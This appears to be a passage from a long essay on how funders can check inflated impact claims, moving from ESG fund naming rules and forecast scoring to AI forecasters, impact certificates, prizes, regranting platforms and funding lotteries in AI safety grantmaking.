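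Funds with environmental or sustainability terms in their names held €17 billion of fossil fuel investments that broke the exclusion rules. Renaming alone cut that total to €6 billion, because funds that dropped the terms left the group without having to sell anything. Urgewald's *Greenwashing in ESG Funds* (2026), a campaign group's account of its own study, puts the investments kept this way at €11.4 billion, over 60% of those originally affected. It also found another €1.9 billion that, by its analysis, funds with green names should have sold.

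Funds that kept their ESG terms cut their exposure to such companies by 40% after the guidelines came out, and they sold faster than other funds. Some may have planned to sell anyway, and keeping the name was easier for funds with little to sell. Still, the names became more accurate, as the guidelines intended. The sales may not have reduced emissions, since someone else bought the shares.

Some managers seem to be saying less about ESG for other reasons. Among funds with similar fossil fuel holdings, those run by US-based managers were about twice as likely to change their names. ESMA had looked for this difference as a possible sign of hostility to ESG in the United States. Investment Officer's *ESG investing retreats in language, not in portfolios* describes the wider pattern in its headline. If managers drop a label because it has become unpopular, their claims may understate what their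 funds do, so investors can't infer from fewer green names that funds are doing less.

In Britain, funds that meet set criteria can use one of four official sustainability labels. The regulator, the FCA, had predicted that up to 45% of 630 eligible funds, or about 280, might use one. Portfolio Adviser's *How has SDR affected UK investment portfolios so far?* counted 80 labelled funds by March 2025, and Fund EcoMarket, a database for financial advisers, counted 134 at the end of that year. The managers of 14 of those 134 didn't want the database to show their funds to users. The three labelled funds that closed in 2025 all had the "Impact" label. Low take-up could mean that the standard keeps out weak funds or that the paperwork deters good ones. The FCA says in *Sustainability Disclosure Requirements labels* that applications have improved as firms have become familiar with the rules.

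The United States extended its own 80% rule to ESG funds in 2023. Large fund groups had until 11 June 2026 to comply and small ones have until 11 December, so it is too early to judge the effect. In February 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission delayed a related requirement for funds to report which investments count towards the 80% (Federal Register, 2026), and proposed to abolish it. Edwards, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *SEC Initiates Review of ESG Fund Names Rule*, see this as part of a broader retreat from ESG regulation. Without those reports, investors will find it harder to check whether a fund's holdings match its name.

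### Outside checks and payment by outcome

The regulator estimated that this reporting would cost about $6,200 per fund each year, which honest funds would have to pay too. The amount is small for a fund with billions of dollars, but the delay alone will save the industry about $90 million.

Self-reporting isn't enough. Even the American PRI signatories who said they applied ESG methods to all their shares had portfolios rated no better than those of non-signatories. Comparing holdings with ratings revealed this, but outside checks are also limited by what they measure. An auditor who confirmed every holding would still not know whether the investor had changed any company.

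An outcome-based contract avoids some of this by setting a price for an agreed result before the work starts. The buyer pays only after someone, ideally independent of the seller, has measured the result. At €50 a tonne, a project that saved 0.5 tonnes would earn €25 and one that saved 5 tonnes would earn €250, regardless of how the buyer felt about them. Investors in the experiment paid almost the same for both.

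Such a contract needs a unit, a measurement and an estimate of what would have happened without the project. If half of the saving would have happened anyway, the payer has in effect paid €100 a tonne. The seller also needs money to live on until the result arrives and, like the teachers paid by test scores, has a reason to neglect anything outside the contract. With impact certificates, a buyer can instead wait until a project is finished and then decide what it was worth.

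The benefits of actual sustainable funds are unclear and hard to quantify, so Dertwinkel-Kalt and colleagues used the same financial product for both of their experimental funds and created the climate benefit by donating to a carbon-offset organisation.

### How far AI safety resembles these markets

Someone who funds AI safety also pays for a benefit that goes mostly to other people and that they may never observe. The distinction between owning good companies and changing them applies to AI safety grants too. Like a green fund's list of holdings, a foundation's list of grants can be entirely accurate without showing what the foundation's own money changed.

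A naming rule would probably do less for AI safety than it has for European funds. A regulator can look up how much of a coal company's revenue comes from coal, but experts disagree about whether some kinds of research make AI safer or merely more useful. If a rule defined "AI safety" strictly, organisations that failed the test could call their work "responsible" or "trustworthy" AI instead, just as funds switched to "Screened".

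AI safety has no standard unit of impact comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide. Its main intended beneficiaries are people who would be harmed in a possible future, so nobody can survey them as a charity could survey refugees about their tents. An outcome-based contract could pay for a detector's test results, but not for a lower chance of catastrophe. Claims of indirect impact are therefore harder to check in AI safety than in most of the cases above, so the lack of exposed exaggeration in the field is weaker evidence of honesty.

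AI safety grantmakers, however, know far more about the projects they support than a retail investor who picks a fund by its name. They can question applicants, compare proposals and ask what would happen without the grant. Whether this protects them from inflated claims depends on the kind of expertise they have. The dedicated impact investors ignored a tenfold difference in impact despite their experience, while the academics, who study how investment affects companies, were much more sceptical than the public. A grantmaker who regularly asks how a project would change someone's decision reasons more like the academics.

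Grantmakers could test which group they resemble by giving half of their assessors a proposal with a well-supported 1% chance of changing a law, and the other half the same proposal with a 10% chance. If both halves offered about the same funding, applicants would gain little by exaggerating the odds, but the fund would be rewarding proposals for mentioning a law regardless of how likely they were to change it.

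## Asking for forecasts and scoring them

If an applicant tells a fund that a new course will strengthen the AI safety talent pipeline, nobody will be able to show that the claim was wrong, whatever happens over the next five years. The fund could instead ask for predictions with dates and probabilities, and later grade the applicant on how close the probabilities came to what happened. Elizabeth's suggestion that application forms ask for percentile outcomes is one version of this.

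If the course has places for 50 people, its organiser might replace the sentence about the pipeline with three forecasts:

| Prediction | Date of check | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least 40 of the 50 participants finish the course | 30 June 2027 | 85% |
| At least 10 have full-time AI safety jobs paid for by someone other than the course's funder | 30 June 2028 | 40% |
| The share of participants in such jobs is at least 10 percentage points higher than among the 50 applicants who narrowly missed a place | 30 June 2028 | 25% |

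Only the comparison with the near-misses bears on counterfactual impact, and its result could be due to chance. If about a fifth of each group would have found such jobs anyway, a gap of 10 percentage points would appear roughly one time in eight even if the course made no difference. The organiser and the fund also need to agree now on who decides what counts as an AI safety job, to avoid a dispute in 2028.

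### The record at Open Philanthropy and GiveWell

No AI safety fund appears to have published grades for its applicants' forecasts. The best record is of forecasts by a funder's own staff. Open Philanthropy's internal write-ups recommending grants had an optional section for predictions, according to *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto 2022). One grantmaker gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Others gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew a grant, and a 75% chance that a trusted expert would think a grantee's work "very good" after two years.

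By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions across all the causes they funded, and 1,345 were ready for scoring. They had marked 743 of these true or false. Another 487 were overdue, mainly because grantmakers wait until a grant comes up for renewal to score its predictions. They had given up on the other 115 because the wording was too vague, checking would have taken too long, or the prediction depended on a condition that never came about. So about 45% of the predictions ready for scoring had not been marked true or false.

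The 743 scored predictions turned out as follows, with Open Philanthropy's ten confidence bands merged into six:

| Stated confidence | Predictions | Share that came true |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 17% |
| 21–40% | 133 | 33% |
| 41–60% | 251 | 53% |
| 61–80% | 224 | 67% |
| 81–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 91–100% | 8 | 63% |

The grantmakers' forecasts were well calibrated, meaning that things they called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. The exception is the top band, which has only eight predictions. The grantmakers had some reason to sound confident, since they were recommending these grants to their seniors, but they didn't overstate the odds by much.

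But a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little. About half of the predicted events happened, so someone who answered 50% every time would also have been calibrated. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the result, also reflects how informative the forecasts are. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff scored 0.217. Untrained newcomers to the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, though on very different questions.

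Prieto splits the staff's score into parts. Poor calibration added only 0.004, and resolution, the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't, subtracted 0.037 out of a possible 0.25. Muehlhauser guesses that people can become calibrated just by knowing the limits of their knowledge, whereas resolution takes research. The staff had spent seconds or minutes on most of their forecasts.

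These figures have several limitations. Grantmakers chose their own questions and usually scored their own answers, so they may have picked events that were easy to predict or scored themselves generously. Staff logged predictions only after Open Philanthropy had approved the grant, so the record leaves out projects it turned down. Almost half of the predictions were for less than two years ahead, and only 13% were for four years or more. Longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as shorter-range ones, but perhaps only because people avoid distant questions that seem impossible to predict.

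Coefficient Giving doesn't appear to have published a later review of its forecasting accuracy. On 30 March 2026 it closed its Forecasting Fund, which supported forecasting research and tools. It still makes some forecasting grants through other funds, and its grantmakers still often predict the results of their own grants.

GiveWell, which recommends grants mostly for health programmes in poor countries, found a similar pattern. Its *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. Staff were slightly too optimistic about likely events and slightly too pessimistic about unlikely ones. They and the organisations they fund were often too optimistic about timelines. In January 2022, for instance, staff gave a 60% chance that a water chlorination programme would reach a certain level of cost-effectiveness by April 2023, but by then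 they didn't have enough new data to calculate it.

Both records mix hiring plans, policy changes and funders' own decisions with results of the funded work. They are decent evidence that grantmakers can estimate the odds of near-term milestones reasonably well, but they don't show how well anyone can predict whether a new research idea will work.

### Why honesty pays if every forecast counts

For a single yes-or-no prediction, the Brier score is (r − x)², where r is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the probability is p but reports r expects a score of

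p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which reflects how uncertain the event is. The other term reaches its minimum of zero when r equals p. A person who believes 0.2 and says 0.2 expects to score 0.16. Saying 0.5 raises the expected score to 0.25, and saying 0.9 raises it to 0.65.

The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) note in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that paying every forecaster $5 whatever they say is also proper, because honesty does no worse than lying. To be useful, a rule has to be strictly proper, as the Brier score is, so that honesty does better than any other answer.

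The proof assumes that the forecaster cares only about the score and that somebody grades the forecast whether or not the fund awards the grant, but neither assumption holds for grant applications.

### Grading only the winners

Suppose a fund supports anyone who reports at least a 0.5 chance of success. An applicant believes the chance is 0.2 and would gain $50,000 from the grant. The fund can only grade projects that go ahead, so it fines each grantee S dollars times their Brier score.

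If the applicant honestly reports 0.2, the fund rejects the project and there is no fine. If they report 0.5, they get the grant, and their Brier score is 0.25 whether the project succeeds or fails. The lie costs 0.25 × S and brings in $50,000, so the fine deters it only if S is more than $200,000.

At that level, an honest applicant who puts the chance of success at 0.6 would pay $32,000 after a success and $72,000 after a failure. Their expected fine is $48,000, nearly everything they gain from the grant. An honest applicant who puts the chance at 0.5 would pay $50,000 whether the project succeeds or fails. The applicant who lied would pay the same, because both submitted 0.5, so the fund can't deter the liar without also driving away this honest applicant. Few independent researchers could pay such fines anyway.

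### Paying the losers, lotteries and track records

The fund could also grade the people it rejects, as long as it asks about events whose outcomes don't depend on the grant. Suppose the applicant's 0.2 is the chance that a regulator will require companies to test for deception by 2029. An honest applicant then expects to be fined 0.16 × S, and the lie adds only 0.09 × S, so S has to exceed about $556,000 to deter it. Because the fund grades everyone, it can offset the fines by first paying each applicant 0.25 × S, so that no honest forecaster expects to lose money. Paying only the winners would cancel the deterrent. With S at $556,000, the honest applicant would expect to come out about $50,000 ahead after being turned down.

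*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) reaches the same conclusion by a more general argument. In its example, a mayor asks the local weather forecaster about rain before choosing between the park and a private hall for a ceremony, and the forecaster is related to the hall's owner. The mayor can get an honest forecast by compensating the forecaster for any loss if the ceremony goes to the park, then adding an ordinary proper score. This requires knowing how much the forecaster cares where the ceremony is held. If the mayor knows this only roughly, the forecaster may still shade the forecast, by an amount that Boutilier shows how to limit. A fund that followed this advice would have to pay rejected applicants about as much as they would have gained from winning, which would soon attract a great many applicants.

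Asking people who don't want the grant avoids that expense, but their forecasts can also be misleading if the fund scores only the projects it chooses. In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which traders forecast the result of each option and the market cancels bets on options nobody takes. Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that traders could gain by steering the choice. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit, and pays each forecaster for improving on the previous forecast. The market puts the chance of profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last forecaster agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If this forecaster reports both beliefs truthfully, the company picks wind and pays nothing, because the forecaster hasn't changed the wind forecast.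 If the forecaster lowers solar to 1/3 but falsely says wind has no chance, the company picks solar and the forecaster expects to be paid for the correction. Similarly, a paid reviewer who noticed that everybody overrated one project could talk down its rival, so that the fund chose the overrated project and paid the reviewer for predicting its failure.

Chen and colleagues proved that a decision market can remove this temptation only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The company then divides each score by the option's chance of being chosen. The researchers compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question per exam. If any question might be graded, and the less likely ones count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them. A fund that rejected 400 applications could enter each in a lottery with a 2% chance of a grant. It would expect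 to fund eight projects it thought weak, and would multiply the scores of forecasts about them by 50.

Those eight grants might be worth paying for as a check on the fund's judgment. But payments multiplied by 50 are very erratic, so *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes scoring forecasts of something the funder can observe whatever it decides. For a grant, this might be the rating that a panel of specialists will later give the proposal. The fund could then always choose the projects it liked best, but its forecasters would be predicting the panel's opinion rather than the projects' actual outcomes. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026), an overview of related work, still describes using decision markets to make real decisions as a generally hard problem.

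A simpler check is the forecaster's track record. Someone might always report 50% for milestones that they privately think have a 20% chance. There is about a 50% chance that none of their first three milestones will happen, but the same is true one time in eight for an honest forecaster who reports 50%. After 20 forecasts, a fund that suspected anyone with six or fewer successes would catch 91% of such exaggerators and wrongly suspect 6% of honest forecasters, assuming the milestones don't all depend on the same event. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), which used data from forecasting tournaments, also found that picking people by their accuracy in an earlier season improved the group's combined forecast.

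An organisation that applies every year can realistically build up twenty graded forecasts, especially if funders share their records. For newcomers, the fund needs a forecast from someone else.

### AI as a second opinion

AI can now cheaply forecast the milestones in every application, which would be slow and expensive if people were hired to do it. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked a system from the company FutureSearch about a new philanthropic project to end respiratory infections, specifically how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The system answered 7%, citing 212 sources, and took five minutes and cost $8. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) gave 5–10%. At $8 per forecast, checking three milestones in each of 500 applications would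 cost $12,000.

Three similar answers don't prove that any of them is right, and nobody can grade them until 2040. On questions with quicker answers, however, the best AI forecasters are now about as good as the best people. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that result on its own benchmark. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench asks only about events that haven't happened yet, so models can't have seen the answers in training. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts used for comparison date from 2024. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts.)

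A live contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids that objection. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that chance could easily explain. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Bots still vary a lot in quality, and a team of all 274 finished 12 points behind the professionals, so a fund should choose its AI forecaster by its record.

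Grants are harder to forecast than most benchmark questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the benchmark questions with known answers are mostly short-term and often about figures in databases. On other questions, forecasters see a prediction market's current price. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared hundreds of forecasters with the prices they had been given and found that none clearly beat those prices. A grant proposal has no market price to start from, and some of the most important facts, such as whether two co-founders get along, aren't online.

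A fund could test an AI system's forecasts on the fund's old applications, but the system may be able to read about how those grants turned out. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives this as a reason to distrust tests on past events. It would be safer to record the system's forecasts for this year's applicants, including the rejected ones, and compare them with what happens later.

The AI doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful. If an applicant gives a milestone a 60% chance and the AI's forecast is 10%, the grantmaker knows what to ask about. The applicant may have a good answer, such as a signed agreement that the AI couldn't have seen. de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, argues in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bare probability is hard to use because decision-makers also need to know why something is likely and what would change the odds. A grantmaker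 can ask an AI many such questions, including how much the odds would change without the grant. Applicants can run the same system on their drafts, and some will then lower their numbers to something defensible while others look for easier milestones.

### Milestones and the effect on AI risk

The main objection is that people will work towards whatever the fund grades. The organiser who predicted ten jobs could admit people who already have job offers. This is the same problem as with Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers, and it's serious here because nobody will ever grade the effect on AI risk. Some outcomes do eventually become visible, but *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) found that past forecasts looking ten or more years ahead were often too imprecise to judge.

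Scoring forecasts can also favour dull projects. An applicant who is 99% sure of publishing a newsletter expects a Brier score of about 0.01, while one who honestly gives an ambitious experiment a 50% chance of success will score 0.25. A fund that ranked applicants by their average scores would prefer the newsletter. It can avoid this by writing the questions itself and comparing each applicant's score with that of an outside forecaster who answered the same questions, since both then face the same difficulty. If the applicant said 70%, the outsider said 40% and the event happened, the applicant scores better, with 0.09 against 0.36.

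Unlike with ordinary targets, people aren't penalized for failing at a long shot if they forecast its chances honestly. Someone who gives a breakthrough a 10% chance and fails gets an excellent score of 0.01. In the $50,000 grant example, the applicant was tempted to lie because the fund required at least a 0.5 chance. A fund looking for rare large successes could drop that requirement and weigh each project's chance of success against the value of succeeding. But then applicants would gain just as much by exaggerating the value, which no scoring rule can check.

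Muehlhauser accepted this limit in the internal document that explained Open Philanthropy's practice. A funder might never know whether its grant caused a success, but it can at least check whether the things it predicted happened about as often as it expected. It seems reasonable to put more trust in someone who has been right about things we can check. But these records can't show whether people who predict hiring and publications well are also good judges of what makes AI safer.

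For the detector of deceptive models, an applicant could give odds that it will work, that officials will ask for a demonstration, and that a rule will require it, each by a set date. They could be scrupulous about all three and still claim that such a rule would halve the chance of catastrophe. If the fund scores only the dated forecasts, applicants who want to exaggerate will do so when they estimate the rule's effect. The fund could avoid this by making that estimate itself, as it would under Elizabeth's proposed list of goals.

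## Paying for results after the fact

Under retroactive funding, researchers do the work first and a funder pays once it can judge the result, so the funder doesn't need the applicant's forecast. Supporters argue that it is easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be. But researchers need an income in the meantime, so somebody has to pay for the work up front and bear the risk that it fails.

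### How an early backer gets repaid

Suppose the two researchers need $50,000 to build their detector of deceptive models, and a foundation promises to pay $200,000 in two years for a detector that passes a trial. The researchers create an impact certificate, whose owners will share whatever the foundation pays. They sell three-quarters of it to an investor for $50,000 and spend the money on the work. After two years, judges chosen by the foundation run the trial.

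| | Detector works | Detector fails |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Pays $200,000 | Pays nothing |
| Investor, after paying $50,000 | Gains $100,000 | Loses $50,000 |
| Researchers, beyond their $50,000 budget | Gain $50,000 | Gain nothing |

If the researchers say the detector has a 40% chance of working and the investor believes them, the investor's share is worth $60,000 on average and is a good buy at $50,000. If the investor makes some calls and decides the chance is really 10%, the share is worth only $15,000 and the researchers get no money. The researchers still have a reason to exaggerate, but the investor stands to lose $50,000 by believing them.

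The foundation pays more per project for this protection. If it gave ordinary grants of $50,000 and more than one project in four succeeded, it would pay less than $200,000 for each working detector. Certificates are cheaper only if fewer than one in four of the projects it would otherwise fund would succeed.

The judges will also have better evidence than a grantmaker reading a plan, but their evidence for indirect claims will still be poor. In the earlier example, a funder gave an indirect claim a weight of 0.2 because its errors had a variance of 4. If waiting five years cut that variance to 1, the right weight would rise to 0.5. By then the judges could see whether a law had passed, but not whether it would have passed without the project.

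### Votes on finished software

The largest trials of retroactive funding have been for software. Optimism, a network built on the cryptocurrency system Ethereum, depends on free tools. Its first retroactive round, in 2021, gave $1 million to 58 projects. The round that ended in January 2024 gave 501 projects 30 million Optimism tokens, then worth roughly $100 million.

About 150 community members could vote in that round, and over 600 projects applied. A project needed votes from at least 17 people to receive anything. Nobody could examine 600 projects properly, so being well known already helped. Applicants campaigned for support, and participants complained of a popularity contest. The software was finished and often open to inspection, but its makers still gained by overstating its importance to voters who had only minutes to spare.

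Later in 2024 Optimism tried a round in which people voted on measures, such as how many people used a project, and a formula then divided 10 million tokens. This left less room for self-promotion, but it gave developers a reason to try to raise their scores and did little for tools whose benefits weren't measured. Inflation seems to have shifted to the time when projects were judged. It is unclear whether there was less of it overall, because nobody appears to have compared the applicants' claims with an independent estimate of what their software had achieved.

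Letting other people challenge an award is a safeguard that takes little effort to set up. When Rocket Pool (2023), another Ethereum project, announced a round that included retrospective awards, it gave anyone two weeks to file a formal dispute. Rivals and users often know which claims are exaggerated. In AI safety, though, a researcher might hesitate to challenge the award of someone who could review their next application.

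Astral Codex Ten and Manifund have tried impact certificates on a much smaller scale. In 2023 they set aside $20,000 for forecasting projects, whose founders could sell shares to investors before the final judging. They opened a broader market the following year. These sums are too small for investors to make a living by spotting inflated claims.

### Prizes in AI safety

Prizes are the most common form of payment for results in AI safety. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, asked for ways to train an AI system to report honestly what it knows. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, mostly in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000. The judges looked for a counterexample to each proposal, so grand claims about the proposal's effect on the world would not have helped.

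Open Philanthropy put $75,000 into a contest on the shutdown problem (how to build AI systems that let people switch them off), according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards*. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize* offers $20,000 for the best research on how AI systems treat one another, with a deadline of 1 May 2027. It also offers follow-on funding, which may bring back the incentive for entrants to exaggerate what they will do next.

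The Corrigibility Research Fund gives prizes for work already done. About two dozen people share the $75,000 awarded so far, or around $3,000 each, which is too little to replace a salary. Harms says the awards are more ad hoc than they should be and reflect one person's view, and asks readers not to take the exact amounts seriously. Harms plans to give out more than $60,000 in December and hopes such prizes will become regular, predictable and large enough for researchers to aim for them.

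A prize can affect what researchers claim when they start a project only if they expect it, as they would with a regular prize. But if the judge stays the same, researchers will learn that judge's taste and write for it, as some grant applicants already do.

### Money with conditions attached

A funder can also pay part of a grant at the start and the rest later. The largest recent example in AI safety is a $160 million grant to Resolution, a research organisation formerly called Sequent. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs".

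About a third of the money therefore depends on hiring rather than on research results. Resolution may never receive all of the $52 million if it overstated how many strong researchers it could attract, but the funder won't learn from this condition whether it overstated how much its research will reduce the risk from AI. An organisation with hiring targets is also tempted to lower its standards, unless the funder checks whom it hired as well as how many.

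Resolution, though, says it will either speed up progress towards reliable alignment or find evidence of why alignment is hard. If a funder paid the last $52 million only for a breakthrough, the researchers would have a strong reason to hide bad news. The funder could instead pay when they finish an agreed test, whatever the result. Resolution also says its grant was confirmed just six weeks after its first conversation with Coefficient, which makes later checks more valuable.

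Persuasion matters more when a large award soon follows a small one. The Laude Institute's Moonshots programme, which has $17.25 million in public money from the NSF and additional funding from the technology industry, gives eight teams $250,000 each. Six months later they compete for $10 million over several years. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Oh Laude-y!*, compares this to a startup accelerator, complete with a "Demo Day". With 40 times the original grant at stake, a team has good reason to spend its last month on the demonstration, because few research ideas can be proven in six months.

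### Paying the people who recommend grants

Lightcone Commons tries to make evaluators' income depend on their reputation, but it doesn't pay applicants by results. On its application form, applicants state what they are working on, what they would do with funding, who is involved, and some logistical details. The form has no question about impact. The evaluators include Elizabeth, who complained about the questions on older forms, and Parikh, who defended them.

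Each evaluator lists projects in the order they would fund them, with amounts. Funders can make their own list, hand some or all of their money to evaluators they trust, or both. When several funders want to fund the same project, they split its cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose one funder with $3 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and another with $1 million wants to give it up to $150,000. The first pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the second pays $25,000. The second then pays the last $50,000 alone.

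Evaluators receive 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so an evaluator trusted with $2 million earns $40,000. Evaluators debate each other's choices, and the platform keeps records that funders can read before deciding whom to trust. An evaluator who is regularly fooled should eventually lose money and influence.

But evaluators receive the fee whether or not the projects succeed, so they, like grant applicants, are rewarded for being persuasive. Lightcone Commons plans a round every three months. If a project takes three years to show results, funders will have trusted its evaluator through a dozen more rounds before they can judge whether the project was a good choice. Funders could hold back half of the fee until the results are known, or ask evaluators for dated forecasts and score them.

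The platform also has a small retroactive element. A funder can give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round allocates money to the same project, the first $10,000 refills their budget. Someone whose choices nobody else supports will run out of money. This resembles a certificate, except that the early backer risks a donor's money and the evaluators mostly judge the project's promise, since it is only a few months old. Lightcone Commons also encourages funders to give bigger budgets to people whose grants prove highly valuable.

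Before the first round, it expected funders to give out $15 million to $25 million, including $10 million from Tallinn if others matched it. It has since published what it funded. Evaluators were due to make recommendations in late October 2026, so it is too early to tell whether they chose well.

Zvi Mowshowitz is one of those evaluators and has worked on four rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which uses much the same method. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026), he writes that the fund's 2026 round had over 200 applications even after a first filter, and that recommenders were supposed to spend 30 hours on them, or about nine minutes each. He spent longer and still felt short of time.

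Lightcone Commons lets evaluators ignore subjects they don't know, which should help. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious. He is more worried that handling so much money could distort what evaluators hear and believe, though he hasn't seen this happen at the older fund. One reader asked whether studying the projects that usually win and applying in the same style would count as gaming.

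### Funding people instead of plans

A fund can back people who have done good work and let them choose what to do next, so that it doesn't have to judge their plans. In effect it pays for past results, but the money arrives in time to fund new work. Some regrantors on Manifund, who give away donors' money as they see fit, already do this. Richard Ngo gave $100,000 to Apart Research, a group that trains AI safety researchers, and said it seemed to have carried out a good idea really well. Gavin Leech gave Apart $5,000 and said, "I like their results".

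*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) provides the best-known evidence, which comes from biology. It studied scientists backed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds people for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. These scientists produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate than similarly accomplished scientists with ordinary government grants, and they also had more flops. The institute picks exceptional people and pays them generously, so the freedom may explain only part of the difference.

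Most of the LTFF's published explanations already cited trust in the person, so paying for past results would be less of a change for AI safety than for academic science. Funders would rely less on promises and more on claims about past work, but people can exaggerate those too. For example, someone who helped write a report can still say that it changed a minister's mind.

### Drawing lots among good proposals

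In a funding lottery, assessors remove the weak proposals and then choose the winners at random. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded grants for unusual ideas this way since 2013. Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed the council's applicants and found that 63% of respondents approved of a lottery for these grants, though fewer wanted one for other kinds (*The Acceptability of Using a Lottery to Allocate Research Funding*).

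Lotteries make most sense if assessors can't rank the good proposals. In *Low Agreement Among Reviewers Evaluating the Same NIH Grant Applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications to the US National Institutes of Health. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the study doesn't show whether reviewers can recognise a bad proposal.

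Choosing grantees by lottery from a shortlist reduces the reward for exaggeration without removing it. Britain's AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications for alignment research, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It also helped the shortlisted applicants sharpen their theories of change, which may have improved some projects and only the presentation of others. If it had drawn 60 names from the 101, each applicant would have had a 59% chance, and the one ranked 70th would have gained nothing by exaggerating their way up to 50th. But the applicant ranked 102nd would still have had a reason to exaggerate to get onto the shortlist.

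Lotteries can also save time. According to its *Effective Altruism Grants project update*, the Centre for Effective Altruism spent about 740 staff hours giving away £500,000 in an early round of small grants, and expected to spend another 100. That is roughly £600 granted per staff hour, not counting the applicants' time. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a one-year fellowship that attracts 300 applicants who each spend a day applying, which together takes more research time than the fellowship funds. A short form followed by a draw would avoid much of that work.

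The main drawback of a lottery is that it will sometimes pass over an outstanding project that assessors had recognised. A fund that looks for rare large successes should therefore keep choosing its clear favourites and draw lots only among the proposals it can't rank. The draw could also include proposals that the fund lacks the time or knowledge to judge. Astral Codex Ten funded 42 of 654 applications in 2025 and turned down some good ideas partly because it couldn't assess them deeply enough. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2024* (2024) says the same of several AI alignment proposals. Giving such proposals a small chance might be better than rejecting them all, provided someone first checks them for possible harm.

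### Long waits and harmful gambles

Applicants without savings can't wait years to be paid. Elizabeth thought retroactive funding or impact certificates might suit her better than any change to an application form, but she could afford to gamble on a project and didn't mind when the money came. Investors can help people who can't take that risk or wait, but those people must first persuade an investor, so a student with no track record would still have to write a convincing pitch.

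Waiting is also expensive. If an investor wants a return of 15% a year, the foundation would have to promise about $200,000 in ten years to raise $50,000 now, even if success were certain. With a 40% chance of success, it would have to promise about $500,000. Investors would also have to trust that the foundation will still exist and still want to pay for the results, and the LTFF lasted only nine years.

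Paying only for results may also favour projects that are likely to succeed, because ambitious research that fails earns nothing. A large enough payment for success would in principle solve this, but a project that costs $500,000 and has a 10% chance of working would need a promised payment of at least $5 million to break even on average, before any allowance for delay. The AI safety prizes described here are all far smaller.

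The hardest problem is that investors can profit from backing projects that do more harm than good on average. Suppose a campaign for an AI law has an even chance of doing $200,000 worth of good or, by turning one party against AI safety, $400,000 worth of harm. On average it does $100,000 worth of harm. But if a funder pays $200,000 for success and nothing for failure, a certificate for the whole campaign is worth $100,000 on average, so an investor would buy it for $50,000. An ordinary grantmaker, deciding in advance, could have refused to fund the campaign.

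The buyer could announce that it will never reward a project that was a bad bet at the start, even if it turned out well. Its judges would then have to estimate what the project's chances had been years earlier, already knowing how it ended, and the project's backers would have an incentive to say that the danger had been small. Making backers pay a deposit that they lose if the project does harm would deter some gambles, but it would also deter honest people with little money.

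Ordinary grants don't penalize anyone for harm afterwards either. In November 2026 Young asked which grants from the 2022 funding boom had been the most harmful and suggested that someone set up a problem-reporting system that accounts for wider effects. Chen replied that AI safety should have a court to rule on allegations within the community. Such a court could keep people who had behaved badly out of later funding rounds, but it would struggle to decide whether a well-meant campaign had made a law less likely.
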